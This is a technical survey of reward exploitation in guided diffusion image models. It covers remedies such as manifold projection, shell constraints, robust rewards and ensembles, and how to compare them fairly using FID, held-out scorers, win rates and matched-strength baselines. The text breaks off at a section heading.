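# Measuring the reward–realism trade-off of remedies for reward exploitation in guided diffusion

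## Reward guidance, its exploitation and four kinds of remedy

A diffusion model is a neural network that makes images by removing noise step by step, starting from pure static. Reward guidance steers the model as it produces an image. A reward is a score computed from an image, such as a classifier's confidence that it shows a goldfinch or a learned prediction of how much people would like it. At each denoising step, the sampling program calculates which small change to the picture would raise the score fastest and adds some of that change. The weights of the pretrained model, or base model, stay fixed. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) lists other current uses of reward models, including reinforcement learning, which changes the base model's weights, and gradient search for a better starting noise, which leaves the denoising steps unchanged.

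Weak reward guidance often helps, but strong guidance tends to produce images that score well and look wrong. This is reward exploitation, which many papers call reward hacking. The measured reward rises without the improvement its designers intended. Most proposed remedies restore some realism but give up some reward. Simply turning the guidance down does the same, so a remedy is worth using only if it offers a better trade-off than that.

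### Removing noise step by step

Training starts from clean images. The training program takes an image x₀, mixes it with Gaussian noise ε, and gets a noisy picture

xₜ = √αₜ · x₀ + √(1 − αₜ) · ε

where αₜ falls from 1 (a clean image) to 0 (pure noise) as the step number t rises. The network receives xₜ and t and learns to predict the noise. Call its prediction ε̂. Turning the formula round then gives an estimate of the clean image hidden in the noisy one:

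x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − αₜ) · ε̂) / √αₜ

Tweedie's formula gives x̂₀, the estimate of the clean image, from the noisy image xₜ. For a perfectly trained network, x̂₀ is the average of all the clean images that could have produced xₜ, each weighted by its probability given xₜ. Near the start of sampling, xₜ is almost pure noise, so many different images could have produced it and their average is blurry. Near the end, there is little doubt about which clean image produced xₜ, so x̂₀ is sharp. Sampling therefore moves from coarse structure to fine detail, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes.

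The sampler does not jump straight to x̂₀. It takes a short step towards it and then asks the network for a fresh estimate. In the version that Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Guidance with Spherical Gaussian Constraint for Conditional Diffusion*, use, the step is

xₜ₋₁ = √αₜ₋₁ · x̂₀ + √(1 − αₜ₋₁ − σₜ²) · ε̂ + σₜ · z

where z is fresh random noise and σₜ sets how much of it goes in.

### The guidance update

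Most ready-made rewards expect clean images, as *Unified Control for Inference-Time Guidance of Denoising Diffusion Models* (2025) points out. A developer can train a new reward that copes with noise, or can keep the old one and feed it x̂₀. Keeping the old one costs nothing in training, and it leads to the update at the centre of this literature:

xₜ₋₁ = (ordinary denoising step) + s · ∇r(x̂₀(xₜ))

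Here r is the reward, ∇ is its gradient with respect to the noisy picture xₜ, and s is the guidance strength. Papers that start from a loss L subtract its gradient, which is equivalent when r = −L. The gradient calculation runs backwards from the reward score through the reward network to x̂₀, then through the denoiser to xₜ. Each step begins from the picture shifted by the previous one, so an early shift affects all later steps.

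Ideal guidance would sample from the reward tilt, the base distribution reweighted by the exponential of the reward. This requires averaging over every clean image compatible with xₜ, but the update above evaluates the reward on only one estimate.

### Why strong guidance exploits the reward

Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026) give the plainest example in *Are we really tilting?*. Their reward is the average value of an image's blue channel minus the averages of the red and green channels. They applied it to FLUX.1-dev, a 12-billion-parameter text-to-image model, and asked for a picture of a fox in a sweater. Strong guidance made the whole picture blue and removed the orange from the fox's fur. With a corrected schedule of guidance strengths, the sweater and background turned blue, but the fox stayed orange. In another picture, of an artist by candlelight, strong guidance removed both the artist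 and the candles.

Four images per setting are enough to illustrate the effect but not to measure it. Nobody knows exactly what the ideal reward tilt would look like for FLUX either, and at a high enough strength it too would favour very blue pictures. The example is still useful because its reward is so simple. Earlier work often attributed exploitation to the complexity of neural reward models, but a sum over colour channels has no hidden weaknesses that a gradient could exploit, so something in the guidance itself must be at fault.

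The clean-image estimate, x̂₀, is a likely source of the problem. *Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold* (Lee and Lee, 2026) shows that an error in the predicted noise is multiplied by (1 − t)/t in x̂₀, where t = 0 is pure noise and t = 1 is a clean image. The factor is 9 at t = 0.1 and 99 at t = 0.01. Guidance has to act in these early steps because they determine the image's overall structure, but the base model's own pull towards realistic images is weakest there. A network that outputs the clean image directly avoids this amplification, but its early estimates are still blurry because the best available guess from near-pure noise is an average of the possible clean images.

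Lee and Lee tested this on a toy problem whose realistic data lie on two crossed lines, embedded in a space of up to 512 dimensions. In 512 dimensions, under the same strong guidance, a network that predicts clean data kept 93.3% of its samples on the lines, while an otherwise identical network that predicts noise kept 0.5%. Some of that failure may have little to do with guidance, because Lee and Lee also cite an experiment without an external reward in which image models trained directly on pixels did far worse when they predicted noise than when they predicted clean images.

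Even a perfect x̂₀ can give the wrong reward, because the reward of an average image generally differs from the average of the images' rewards. For example, if a noisy picture could still become a fox facing left or a fox facing right, x̂₀ is an overlay of both, and guidance uses the reward of that overlay. Yang and colleagues call the difference between the reward of the average and the average reward the Jensen gap. They prove that, under certain assumptions about the loss and the remaining uncertainty, it grows at least in proportion to the number of dimensions. The gap doesn't necessarily cause an error in the gradient, though. If it is the same size everywhere, it raises or lowers the reward without changing which direction improves it.

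Dandapanthula and Boffi quantify the error in the push for a simple bell-shaped distribution and a quadratic reward. The correct strength in that case is the nominal strength λ divided by 1 + 2λv, where v is the remaining variance in the clean image given the noisy one. Practical guidance, which relies on one or a few sampled guesses, omits this division, so it pushes too hard, and the excess is largest early on, when v is largest. Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026) accept this diagnosis in *Steepest Guidance* and design their method to avoid the bias. It is less certain how far the result carries over to photographs, but the blue fox is what it would predict.

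Learned rewards add a weakness of their own. A 256 by 256 pixel image in three colours is a point in a space of 196,608 dimensions, and almost every point in that space is static. Realistic images fill only a thin region, called the data manifold. *Manifold Preserving Guided Diffusion* (He, Murata and colleagues, 2024) builds its method on this idea. A reward gradient can point anywhere in the full space, including off the manifold, where the reward model has had no training. The denoiser is also unreliable there, since it was trained only on noisy versions of real images. Once a gradient step moves the image outside what the denoiser was trained on, the next x̂₀ is likely to be worse, and the next gradient is computed from that worse estimate.

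Ordinary training rewards a classifier for correct labels and leaves its gradients largely to chance. Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022), in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, cite a proof that one can alter a classifier's gradients arbitrarily without changing its loss or accuracy. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024) show the consequences in *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance*, where they used a standard classifier trained on clean images to steer a diffusion model towards the class "indigo bird". They plotted the classifier's loss for one successful run and one failed run. The loss ended low in both, so it did not indicate that the second run had failed.

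Lee and Lee call failures like this catastrophic and distinguish them from graceful failures, where guidance misses the target class but still produces a believable image. Classifier accuracy ranks the two in the wrong order, because it counts a distorted picture as correct if the classifier accepts it and a good picture of the wrong bird as incorrect.

In recent text-to-image tests, gradient guidance improved results on one set of prompts and worsened them on another. Gourabathina, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling*, ran two gradient-guidance methods, Universal Guidance and FreeDoM, on Stable Diffusion v1.4. Both used rewards built on CLIP, a network that scores how well a picture matches a caption. On GenEval, which uses separate vision models to check whether a picture contains what the prompt requested, the base model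 succeeded 45.3% of the time, Universal Guidance 40.4% and FreeDoM 38.2%. On prompts for rare combinations of objects, graded by GPT-4o, the base model scored 37.0, Universal Guidance 43.3 and FreeDoM 49.4. The GenEval losses are consistent with reward exploitation but do not prove it, because the comparison does not report how much the CLIP score rose. Both methods were also baselines for a rival technique and might have done better with more tuning.

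### Four remedies

Lowering s can reduce exploitation without any of the remedies, so it is the baseline they have to beat. *DiffRGD* (2026) explains that too large a step takes the sample off the manifold, while too small a step gives too little guidance. Yang and colleagues add that small steps usually mean taking more steps, which slows sampling. The four remedies below try instead to keep the guidance strong and make it less harmful.

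Manifold projection changes the direction of the update. One part of the gradient runs along the data manifold, turning one realistic image into another, and the rest points off it. Projection keeps only the first part. In MPGD (Manifold Preserving Guided Diffusion), He and colleagues do this with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. The code is too short to store arbitrary pixel patterns, so a gradient that passes through the autoencoder should lose most of its unrealistic part. MPGD then applies the gradient to x̂₀ itself, which avoids the compute-heavy backward pass through the denoiser. The supporting proofs assume a flat manifold and a perfect autoencoder. *DiffRGD* attributes instability to the reliance on an imperfect autoencoder, although He and colleagues report that a good imperfect one has a similar effect in practice.

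A shell constraint changes the length of the update. In high dimensions, random Gaussian noise almost always has nearly the same length, so it falls in a thin shell. With n dimensions and noise of size σ, that length is about √n · σ, or roughly 443σ for the 256-pixel image above. Ordinary guidance adds its gradient to the noise and can land well outside the shell. DSG, the method of Yang and colleagues, blends the gradient direction with the random noise and rescales the result to exactly √n · σ. A parameter called the guidance rate sets the blend, from all noise to all gradient. This permits strong steering, but the step's direction can still be very unlike that of random noise. Random noise has a component of only about 1σ along any one chosen direction, while DSG at the maximum guidance rate moves the full 443σ along the gradient.

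Making the reward robust changes the gradient it provides. Kawar and colleagues train their classifier on images that an attacker has slightly altered to make it answer wrongly. To lower its training loss, the classifier has to rely on features that survive these alterations. The gradients of classifiers trained this way tend to look like parts of the target object, whereas ordinary gradients look like noise. Their classifier also trains on images at every noise level, so guidance with it needs no clean-image estimate. Shen and colleagues avoid retraining by averaging the gradient over several randomly altered copies of x̂₀, which smooths out directions that raise the reward only for one exact arrangement of pixels.

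A reward ensemble changes the objective. *ReNO* (Eyring, Karthik and colleagues, 2024) steers with a weighted sum of four scorers, CLIP and three learned models of human preference. The scorers were trained on different data, so the hope is that an image which exploits one will gain little from the others. Unlike the other methods, ReNO applies the gradient to the starting noise of a generator that makes an image in a single step. It adjusts the noise for at most about 50 rounds, with a penalty that keeps the noise at a typical length. These safeguards matter even without the ensemble. When Eyring and colleagues used only a colour reward, much like the blueness score, on a picture of a car, the car changed colour first and the background began to follow, but the picture never collapsed into solid colour within the few rounds they ran.

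Every one of these remedies can lower the reward, and the drop has two possible causes. In the fox example, the blueness score may fall because the fur stays orange, which means the remedy has blocked exploitation, or because the sweater never turns blue, which means it has blocked a change that would have raised the reward and that a real photograph could easily show. Projection in particular carries the second risk. *ManifoldGD* (2026), which splits guidance in the same way, warns that strict projection can over-smooth because it restricts movement through valid parts of the manifold. A realism score such as FID (Fréchet Inception Distance, a statistical comparison of generated images with a reference set) can't distinguish the two causes alone, since a remedy that barely steers will also return realistic pictures. The measuring problem is to tell blocked exploitation from blocked improvement,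 which requires evidence from outside the reward used for steering, such as a scorer that played no part in it.

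## What is measured and how two methods can be compared fairly

Researchers use four measures to tell whether a remedy has blocked reward exploitation or real improvement: a curve of reward against realism, a scorer not used for steering, a statistical distance between sets of images, and a count of how often a judge prefers one method's images. With any of these measures, the obvious comparison, running the same guidance strength with and without the remedy, can give the wrong answer.

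### The reward–fidelity curve

To draw a reward–fidelity curve, an experimenter runs one method at several guidance strengths, generates a set of images at each, and plots each set's average reward against a measure of its realism. The curve typically starts near the base model's results and ends with high reward but damaged images.

One point dominates another if it is at least as good on both axes and better on at least one. One curve dominates another if, for every point on the second curve, the first has a point that dominates it. A method's undominated points form its Pareto front. Dominance is the most convincing result because it doesn't require deciding how much realism a unit of reward is worth. If the curves cross, the better method depends on how much reward the user wants.

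An early example comes from Jia, Nan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Fine-Tuning Two-Step Diffusion Models via Learning Differentiable Latent-Space Surrogate Reward*. They trained fast two-step image generators to score well on ImageReward, a network that predicts how people would rate a picture for a given prompt. They then plotted FID against ImageReward for their own method, LaSRO, and three rivals, and LaSRO had the best curve. Because fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the points are checkpoints after 1,000 to 5,000 training updates, and stopping training earlier corresponds to using weaker guidance.

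The LaSRO paper's main table is harder to interpret than its curves. The table lists each method at the checkpoint with its lowest FID, where LaSRO has an ImageReward of 0.998 and the next-best method has 0.836. It doesn't give those FIDs, so only the curves can show whether the extra reward came with a loss of realism.

A more recent curve measures fidelity differently. Chang, Kim and Ye (2025), in *Training-Free Reward-Guided Image Editing via Trajectory Optimal Control*, edit existing pictures to raise a reward. Their method repeatedly adjusts the whole sampling path, whereas ordinary guidance corrects one step at a time. On 100 images, they plotted ImageReward against LPIPS, a distance between the original and edited pictures based on a neural network's features. They report that their method had the dominant Pareto front across a range of guidance scales.

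LPIPS measures how much an edit changes a picture, not how real the result looks. In the paper's main table, which covers 300 images, the crudest baseline is gradient ascent, which adds the reward gradient directly to the pixels without a diffusion model. It beats the new method on both ImageReward (1.909 against 1.891) and LPIPS (0.147 against 0.172, where lower is better). Yet 42 participants rated its image quality at an average of 2.53 out of 5, against 3.36 for the new method. Small pixel changes can inflate the reward score and leave visible artefacts while barely changing LPIPS, so a curve that uses only LPIPS to measure fidelity can favour exploitation.

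### Held-out rewards and circular evaluation

Chang and colleagues also graded the edits with scorers that were not used in the steering. One was *Human Preference Score v2* (2023), or HPS v2, which its developers trained on 798,000 human comparisons between pictures. The unedited images scored 0.2385 on it. Gradient ascent lowered that to 0.2247, and the new method raised it to 0.2526.

The held-out gap turns this kind of check into one number:

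gap = (gain on steering reward) / σ₁ − (gain on held-out reward) / σ₂

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two scores over the images before steering. Dividing by them is necessary because ImageReward moves by whole units and HPS v2 by hundredths. If guidance raises the steering reward by 2 standard deviations and the held-out reward by 0.5, the gap is 1.5. The editing table gives averages without standard deviations, so it doesn't allow this calculation, but the signs of the changes are still informative. Only the new method raised both scores, while gradient ascent and all three guided-sampling baselines raised ImageReward by more than 1.4 and lowered HPS v2.

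A large gap can arise without exploitation if the two scorers measure different things. With the blueness reward from the fox example, a human-preference model's score might not change at all even if the sweater turned convincingly blue. The held-out scorer therefore has to measure the same quality as the steering reward. A small gap can also mislead, because the gap is zero both when guidance does nothing and when it exploits a flaw that both scorers share.

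Circular evaluation means grading images with the network that steered them or with a closely related one. Lee and Lee explain that if the two networks have similar biases in their features, the grader may miss artefacts that the steering network's gradients introduced. They give the example of FreeDoM, which used identical networks for guidance and evaluation. MPGD, the projection method, has the same problem with a face-recognition network.

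Measuring the result with a different network from the same family as the one used for guidance may not help much. In a style-transfer test by Lee and Lee, one version of CLIP steered images towards the style of a painting and another measured how well the style matched. For one diffusion model, raising the guidance strength from 0.5 to 10 improved the style distance from 5.62 to 5.30. Someone choosing by style distance alone would therefore have picked 10, although the share of images in which a separate classifier could still recognise the original subject fell from about 80% to 1.5% over the same range.

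Scorers with different names can also share an origin. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Jena, Taghibakhshi et al., 2024) points out that several popular preference scorers were made by fine-tuning CLIP. A held-out scorer is more convincing if its architecture and training data differ from those of the steering reward.

### Distances between sets of images

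A scorer that grades one image at a time can't detect that guidance keeps producing nearly the same picture. For that, researchers compare whole sets. FID passes a generated set and a reference set through Inception-v3, an image classifier, and records 2,048 feature values for each image. It then summarises each set by the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of those features:

FID = ‖μᵣ − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ_g − 2(ΣᵣΣ_g)^½)

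The subscripts r and g denote the reference set and the generated set, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term compares the averages of the two sets, and the second compares their spreads.

With a single feature, the formula reduces to (μᵣ − μ_g)² + (σᵣ − σ_g)². Suppose the reference set has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A generator with the right spread but a mean of 0.5 gets an FID of 0.25, and so does one with the right mean but half the spread. The first might be distorting every picture, while the second might be making realistic pictures that are too alike. *CADMA* (2026) objects that neither FID nor a newer measure, CMMD, shows whether a better score comes from fidelity, diversity or both.

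CMMD and KID replace the FID formula with the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. This uses a kernel, a function that gives a number for how similar two feature vectors are:

MMD² = (average similarity within the reference set) + (average similarity within the generated set) − 2 × (average similarity between the sets)

KID compares two sets of images using a polynomial kernel on Inception features, and CMMD uses a Gaussian kernel on CLIP features. For both, the expected value is zero if the two sets come from the same distribution. Neither assumes that a mean and a covariance fully describe the images. According to *M3-Score* (2026), KID is also much more reliable than FID on small samples, where FID is biased, but it still misses any differences that Inception features don't capture.

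CMMD has CLIP's blind spots instead, so it is a questionable measure for images that a CLIP-based reward has steered. Circularity can affect distribution measures as well as scorers. *Retrieval-Seeded Diffusion for Semantic Flow Models* (2026) tests a sampling method on several generators, including SeFi-Image, which works in a space built on features from the image network DINOv2. The new method ranked first in all nine settings by Fréchet distance on DINOv2 features, and in eight by CMMD. The exception was SeFi-Image on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, where the new method did worse, with a CMMD of 0.602 against 0.559 for the generator's standard sampler. The paper treats CMMD as the more independent measure for that generator.

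All these distances depend on the reference set. FID against real photographs measures how closely the generated images match that particular collection, while FID against the base model's own outputs measures how far guidance has moved the model. The base model's flaws add only to the first distance. Jena and colleagues use the base model's outputs as the reference, which gives the base model a perfect score by construction. A method that made more lifelike pictures than the base model would still score worse.

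Guidance is meant to move samples away from the base model's distribution, so some distance from it is expected even without exploitation. Suppose a feature x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 in the base model, and the reward is x itself. The reward tilt multiplies the density by exp(λx), which shifts the mean to λ and leaves the variance at 1. Ideal guidance therefore has an FID of λ² from the base model, or 4 at λ = 2, with no exploitation. *Diversify Diffusion with Temperature Sampling and Variance-Corrective Time Shifting* (2026) reports the same problem with CMMD, which penalizes the method for deliberately departing from the training distribution.

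Jena and colleagues try to remove this penalty with a measure that ignores any shift in the mean and compares only the spread of the two sets, using the eigenvalues of their covariance matrices. This suits their interest in diversity, but it would be a misleading measure of realism, because images that all shared the same distortion could keep the right spread and score well.

FID depends on the choice of reference images even when they are all real photographs. Lee and Lee note that steering towards a single bird species raises the FID against the whole of ImageNet however good the pictures are, so they also measure FID against bird photographs alone. The choice of reference can reverse a result even without steering. Lee and Pak (2026), in *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and varied the number of denoising steps from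 15 to 50. More steps generally improved the pictures, as measured by ImageReward. FID also improved when the reference was either of two collections of faces, but it got worse when the reference was COCO, ImageNet or Flickr30K, which all show a wide range of subjects. Replacing FID with KID, or Inception with DINOv2, did not remove the dependence on the reference set.

Lee and Pak's explanation is that FID follows realism more closely when the reference images are tightly clustered, and diversity more closely when they are spread out. Six collections are few for testing this, and ImageReward is an imperfect measure of quality. Still, the reversal means that a lower FID on COCO is weak evidence that pictures look better. Lee and Pak also cite *Tortoise and Hare Guidance* (2025), where tuning a setting to minimise FID gave the worst ImageReward. That is a reason for caution about the lowest-FID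 checkpoints in the table by Jia and colleagues, whose reference collection, MJHQ-30K, fell between the two groups in Lee and Pak's experiment.

### Precision and recall

Precision and recall measure realism and diversity separately, whereas FID combines them into one score. The program draws a sphere around each reference image in feature space, reaching to its k-th nearest neighbour among the other reference images. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one of these spheres. Recall is the share of reference images that fall inside at least one sphere built the same way around the generated images. A generator that makes a few realistic images over and over has high precision and low recall.

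Jena and colleagues prove that if the only goal is to maximise expected reward, the best distribution puts all its probability on the single top-scoring image, so even a perfect reward model wouldn't prevent this collapse onto one image.

Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, show that precision and recall can fail to show that two identical distributions match, and that outliers distort both measures. A reference image far from the others gets a very large sphere, and any bad image inside it counts as realistic. The paper proposes density, which counts how many reference spheres contain each generated image, and coverage, the share of reference spheres that contain at least one generated image.

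Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025) argue in *Position* that all current fidelity and diversity metrics are flawed. They tested six pairs of metrics, including the two above, on 14 simple problems with known answers. In one problem, the generator gradually loses nine of the ten clusters in the real data. When they checked whether each metric served its basic purpose, the best fidelity metric passed 9 of the 14 tests and the best diversity metric passed 7.

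Two of the failures are especially relevant to reward exploitation. All twelve measures failed when the real and generated data differed greatly in one dimension and matched in many others, because the matching dimensions hide the difference when distances are calculated. An exploit that strongly changes a few features and leaves the rest alone would look like this. Nine of the twelve also failed on points from the surfaces of two spheres with different radii. Those sets don't overlap, so every measure should have given a low score.

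These are toy problems, and two use spreadsheet-like data that has little to do with images. Räisä and colleagues reply that a measure that fails in many simple settings is unlikely to work in complex ones, which seems right, at least as a reason not to take a score at face value. They conclude that no current measure can show that a generator is good in absolute terms. Density, for instance, is about 1 when the distributions match but rose to about 200 in some cases where they didn't.

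Comparing two methods is less demanding, as long as the features, reference set, image processing and sample sizes are the same, because some of the errors should affect both methods equally. *TRIG* (2026) notes that resizing and compression change the features and therefore the score, which is why the processing must match. The 14 tests did not include FID, KID or CMMD, so they are not evidence for or against those measures.

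### Win rates

For a win rate, a judge looks at two pictures made from the same prompt, one by each method. The judge can be a person, a language model that accepts images, or a preference scorer. Over N prompts,

win rate of A = (number of prompts for which the judge prefers A's picture) / N

When two methods are evenly matched, a win rate measured on 100 prompts has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Counting ties as losses for one method pulls its win rate below 50% even when the two are equally good.

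People can notice artefacts that no scorer has learned to detect, but their answers depend on the question, so it helps to ask about different qualities separately. Jena and colleagues collected more than 1,500 votes from 36 participants on diversity, image quality and match to the prompt. A win rate leaves out the size of each win, so a method that is slightly better on 60 of 100 prompts and ruins the images for the other 40 still wins 60%.

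The result of a comparison depends heavily on the baseline, as *Guidance Matters* (2026) demonstrates for classifier-free guidance. In this standard way of making a text-to-image model follow its prompt, the sampler runs the network with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. It needs no external reward, but its strength complicates comparisons in the same way. *Guidance Matters* calculates how far each of eight newer methods pushes in the direction of ordinary classifier-free guidance, then reruns ordinary guidance at that effective strength.

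Several of the new methods applied stronger guidance than their nominal setting suggested. On Stable Diffusion XL with 3,200 prompts, averaged over five automatic scorers, CFG++ won 61% of comparisons with ordinary guidance at its default strength, but 53% when ordinary guidance was set to a matching strength. Self-Attention Guidance fell from 60% to 53%. A decoy method that randomly blanks out words in the prompt, designed to show how easily a method can appear to help, won 56% against the default and 48% after matching. The strongest method, Z-Sampling, dropped from 70% to 62%, so it kept some of its advantage.

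The five automatic scorers do not provide independent evidence. For the prompt "An astronaut riding a horse", HPS v2 rose from 31.45 to 32.60 as the guidance scale went from 5.5 to 20, even though the pictures had started to deteriorate. *Guidance Matters* attributes this partly to human preference data, in which people tend to favour bright colours. The same bias can hide a real improvement. APG, a method that reduces excessive saturation, had a win rate of only 41% both before and after matching, and the paper argues that the scorers can't show APG's real performance. This problem is likely to arise in tests of any remedy for garish, over-guided pictures.

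### The lower-strength baseline

The methods in that study often pushed harder than their settings implied. A remedy for reward exploitation can do the opposite. Manifold projection, for example, removes part of the gradient, so it may push less at the same nominal strength. Any gain in realism would then come from the weaker push rather than from the projection itself.

The lower-strength baseline tests for this. The experimenter runs guidance without the remedy, lowers its strength until the average reward equals that of the remedied method, and compares the realism of the two methods at this matched reward. If no tested strength gives exactly the right reward, the experimenter can interpolate between neighbouring points on the curve or run an extra strength between them. A remedy should outperform this baseline because lowering the strength requires no new code or training.

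The exchange rate puts a number on the trade:

exchange rate = (FID before − FID after) / (reward before − reward after)

The numbers in this table are invented. Both methods use the same reward and reference photographs, and each exchange rate uses plain guidance at strength 8 as its starting point.

| Method (invented data) | Guidance strength | Reward | FID | FID points gained per unit of reward lost |
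|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain guidance | 8 | 1.20 | 42 | – |
| Plain guidance | 6 | 1.10 | 31 | 110 |
| Plain guidance | 4 | 0.90 | 24 | 60 |
| With remedy | 8 | 0.90 | 28 | 47 |
| With remedy | 12 | 1.10 | 29 | 130 |

At guidance strength 8, the remedy lowers the FID from 42 to 28 but also lowers the reward by 0.30, to 0.90. Reducing the guidance strength to 4 without the remedy gives the same reward and a lower FID of 24. Plain guidance is therefore the better option for a reward of 0.90.

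At a reward of 1.10 the result reverses. The remedy at strength 12 has an FID of 29, and plain guidance at strength 6 has an FID of 31. The curves cross, so neither method is better at every reward, and the remedy is useful only to someone who needs a high reward. A fair comparison needs several matched rewards, because a test at only one would not have shown this reversal.

The exchange rate also depends on the starting point. Plain guidance gains 110 points per unit as the reward falls to 1.10 but only 60 as it falls to 0.90, because the first reduction removes the worst damage. A remedy's exchange rate therefore means little without the rate for plain guidance from the same starting point to the same reward. Rates for different reward functions or reference sets aren't comparable, because the units differ. If a remedy improves realism without lowering the reward, it dominates its starting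 point and there is no exchange rate to calculate.

Adding reward and realism into one score, instead of keeping them on two axes, has a drawback that *Traversing the Satisfaction-Diversity Frontier in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2026) explains for reward and diversity. The weights fix in advance how much of one quality makes up for a loss in the other, so a method can reach a high total by sacrificing one of them.

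Two methods can have the same measured reward even if one reached it through real improvement and the other partly through exploitation, and FID may not detect the difference. Matching the steering reward and then comparing both a held-out reward and realism addresses this problem. If the remedied images do better on a suitable held-out scorer at the same steering reward, the remedy has helped even when the FIDs are equal. Computation needs a similar check because some remedies take much longer to run. Chang and colleagues gave their baselines extra optimisation steps and found that, at equal computation, the baselines still had lower reward and changed the source image more.

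Jena and colleagues included a close equivalent of the lower-strength baseline in their study of fine-tuning. They stored the effect of reward training in separate add-on weights, called LoRA weights. Multiplying these weights by a number between 0 and 1 moves the model partway back to the base model without extra computation. Their own remedy, Annealed Importance Guidance, relies on the base model in the early denoising steps and gradually shifts to the fine-tuned model in the later ones.

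The remedy had the better trade-off overall, but its lead depended on the measure. Simple scaling was competitive on FID but clearly worse on recall and on the paper's measure of spread, especially with Stable Diffusion XL. This fits the idea that early steps determine an image's overall composition, so using the base model for those steps should restore variety in particular. Participants in the user study compared the remedy only with the fully fine-tuned model, not with a scaled-down version, so their votes don't show that people would prefer the remedy to simple scaling.

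## Manifold projection and shell constraints run side by side

*DiffRGD*, presented at the computer-vision conference ECCV in 2026, compares manifold projection and shell constraints on the same images with the same base model. Comparisons between guidance methods are easiest to trust when one team runs them all this way. The paper reimplements five earlier methods in one codebase. DPS (Diffusion Posterior Sampling) and FreeDoM use reward guidance without a remedy, MPGD uses manifold projection, and DSG uses a shell constraint. ADMMDiff keeps two copies of the image, one following the denoiser and the other the reward, and penalises differences between them. The paper's own method, also called DiffRGD, is a modified shell constraint.

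Every reward in the study is a task loss with its sign reversed, such as the mismatch between a generated face and a given sketch. None is a learned model of human preference, so the results are only indirect evidence about preference rewards.

### From a fixed sphere to a tangent step

Let μₜ be the ordinary denoising step without its random noise. DSG keeps the noise's usual length, √n · σₜ, and chooses its direction. It looks for the point with the lowest loss on the sphere of that radius around μₜ, treating the loss as linear. A linear function on a sphere is lowest directly opposite its gradient g, so the answer needs no search:

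xₜ₋₁ = μₜ − √n · σₜ · g / ‖g‖

Only the direction of g matters here, so multiplying the loss by ten changes nothing. Yang and colleagues consider this a practical advantage because similar settings work for almost all their tasks.

This is the step at the maximum guidance rate. At a lower rate η, DSG blends in random noise ε by computing

d = (1 − η) · σₜ · ε − η · √n · σₜ · g / ‖g‖

and then rescales d to length √n · σₜ before adding it to μₜ. Yang and colleagues recommend rates between 0.05 and 0.2. Even these are strong. At η = 0.1, about 11% of the step's length runs along the gradient, or 49σ for a 256-pixel colour image, against about 1σ for pure noise. At η = 0.3 it is 175σ. All of these steps end on the sphere, but the base model would almost never take them by itself.

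DiffRGD changes the procedure as follows:

1. It draws ordinary random noise. The length of the noise, σₜ · r, sets the radius of the sphere, and its direction gives the starting point x.
2. It runs the denoiser at x and computes the gradient g of the loss there.
3. It removes the part of g that points towards or away from the centre μₜ. The remainder, v, is tangent to the sphere.
4. It moves from x to x − ηv, which lies slightly outside the sphere, and rescales the distance from μₜ to bring the point back.

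The sampler repeats the last three operations three times before moving to the next denoising step. In symbols, one round is

v = g − [(x − μₜ) · g / ‖x − μₜ‖²] (x − μₜ)

x ← μₜ + σₜ · r · (x − μₜ − ηv) / ‖x − μₜ − ηv‖

The random radius can hardly matter for images of this size, though *DiffRGD* presents it as an advantage over DSG's fixed one. By the paper's formula, r has a mean of 443 and a standard deviation of about 0.7, or 0.16% of the mean. The other changes are much larger. DiffRGD starts from a random sample and turns it towards lower loss, using three fresh gradients where DSG uses one. The study doesn't test these changes separately, so it is unclear which accounts for the gains.

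A constant radius also doesn't guarantee that the image stays typical of the base model. The paper checks this by measuring the average squared noise per dimension, scaled so that undisturbed sampling gives 1. With 20 of 100 steps left, the value was 1.80 for DPS and 1.37 for DiffRGD. The comparison doesn't include DSG.

### Restoring damaged photographs

In the restoration tests, the sampler has to reconstruct a photograph from a damaged copy. The loss applies the same damage to the generated image and measures how far the result is from the damaged copy. The tables don't include this loss, so we can't draw a reward–fidelity curve from them. They do compare each generated image with the original photograph, which the sampler never sees, so it is harder for a method to score well by exploiting the loss.

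One of these comparisons uses PSNR, a logarithmic measure of pixel accuracy on which a 3-point increase means half the squared error. The table below gives PSNR (higher is better), then FID (lower is better). Each method took 1,000 denoising steps on 150 face photographs.

| Method | Inpainting | 4× super-resolution | Gaussian deblurring | Motion deblurring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPS (no remedy) | 30.44 / 42.68 | 26.03 / 80.05 | 25.88 / 69.38 | 24.47 / 80.75 |
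| MPGD (projection) | 27.51 / 68.24 | 24.40 / 101.50 | 24.07 / 95.12 | 23.15 / 106.99 |
| DSG (shell) | 31.03 / 36.30 | 26.71 / 74.67 | 27.45 / 75.85 | 26.80 / 87.96 |
| DiffRGD (shell) | 34.04 / 21.88 | 27.77 / 63.94 | 26.80 / 63.83 | 25.84 / 72.26 |
| ADMMDiff | 32.38 / 29.52 | 26.48 / 96.69 | 26.57 / 79.30 | 27.26 / 72.92 |

Projection does worse than no remedy on every task. The study's two other measures, SSIM (a comparison of local structure) and LPIPS, show the same result. MPGD reduces both accuracy and realism, so there is no trade-off rate to calculate.

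DSG beats DPS on both PSNR and FID for inpainting and super-resolution. On the two deblurring tasks, it improves PSNR by 1.6 and 2.3 points but worsens FID by 6.5 and 7.2 points. A remedy for exploitation should do the opposite, giving up some PSNR to improve FID. A lower guidance rate might have fixed this, but the study ran only one setting per task.

DiffRGD outperforms DPS on all four measures in all four tasks, but ADMMDiff outperforms DiffRGD on most measures for motion deblurring. DiffRGD is also slower than DPS, averaging 32 seconds per image compared with 22.

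### How the step budget changes the ranking

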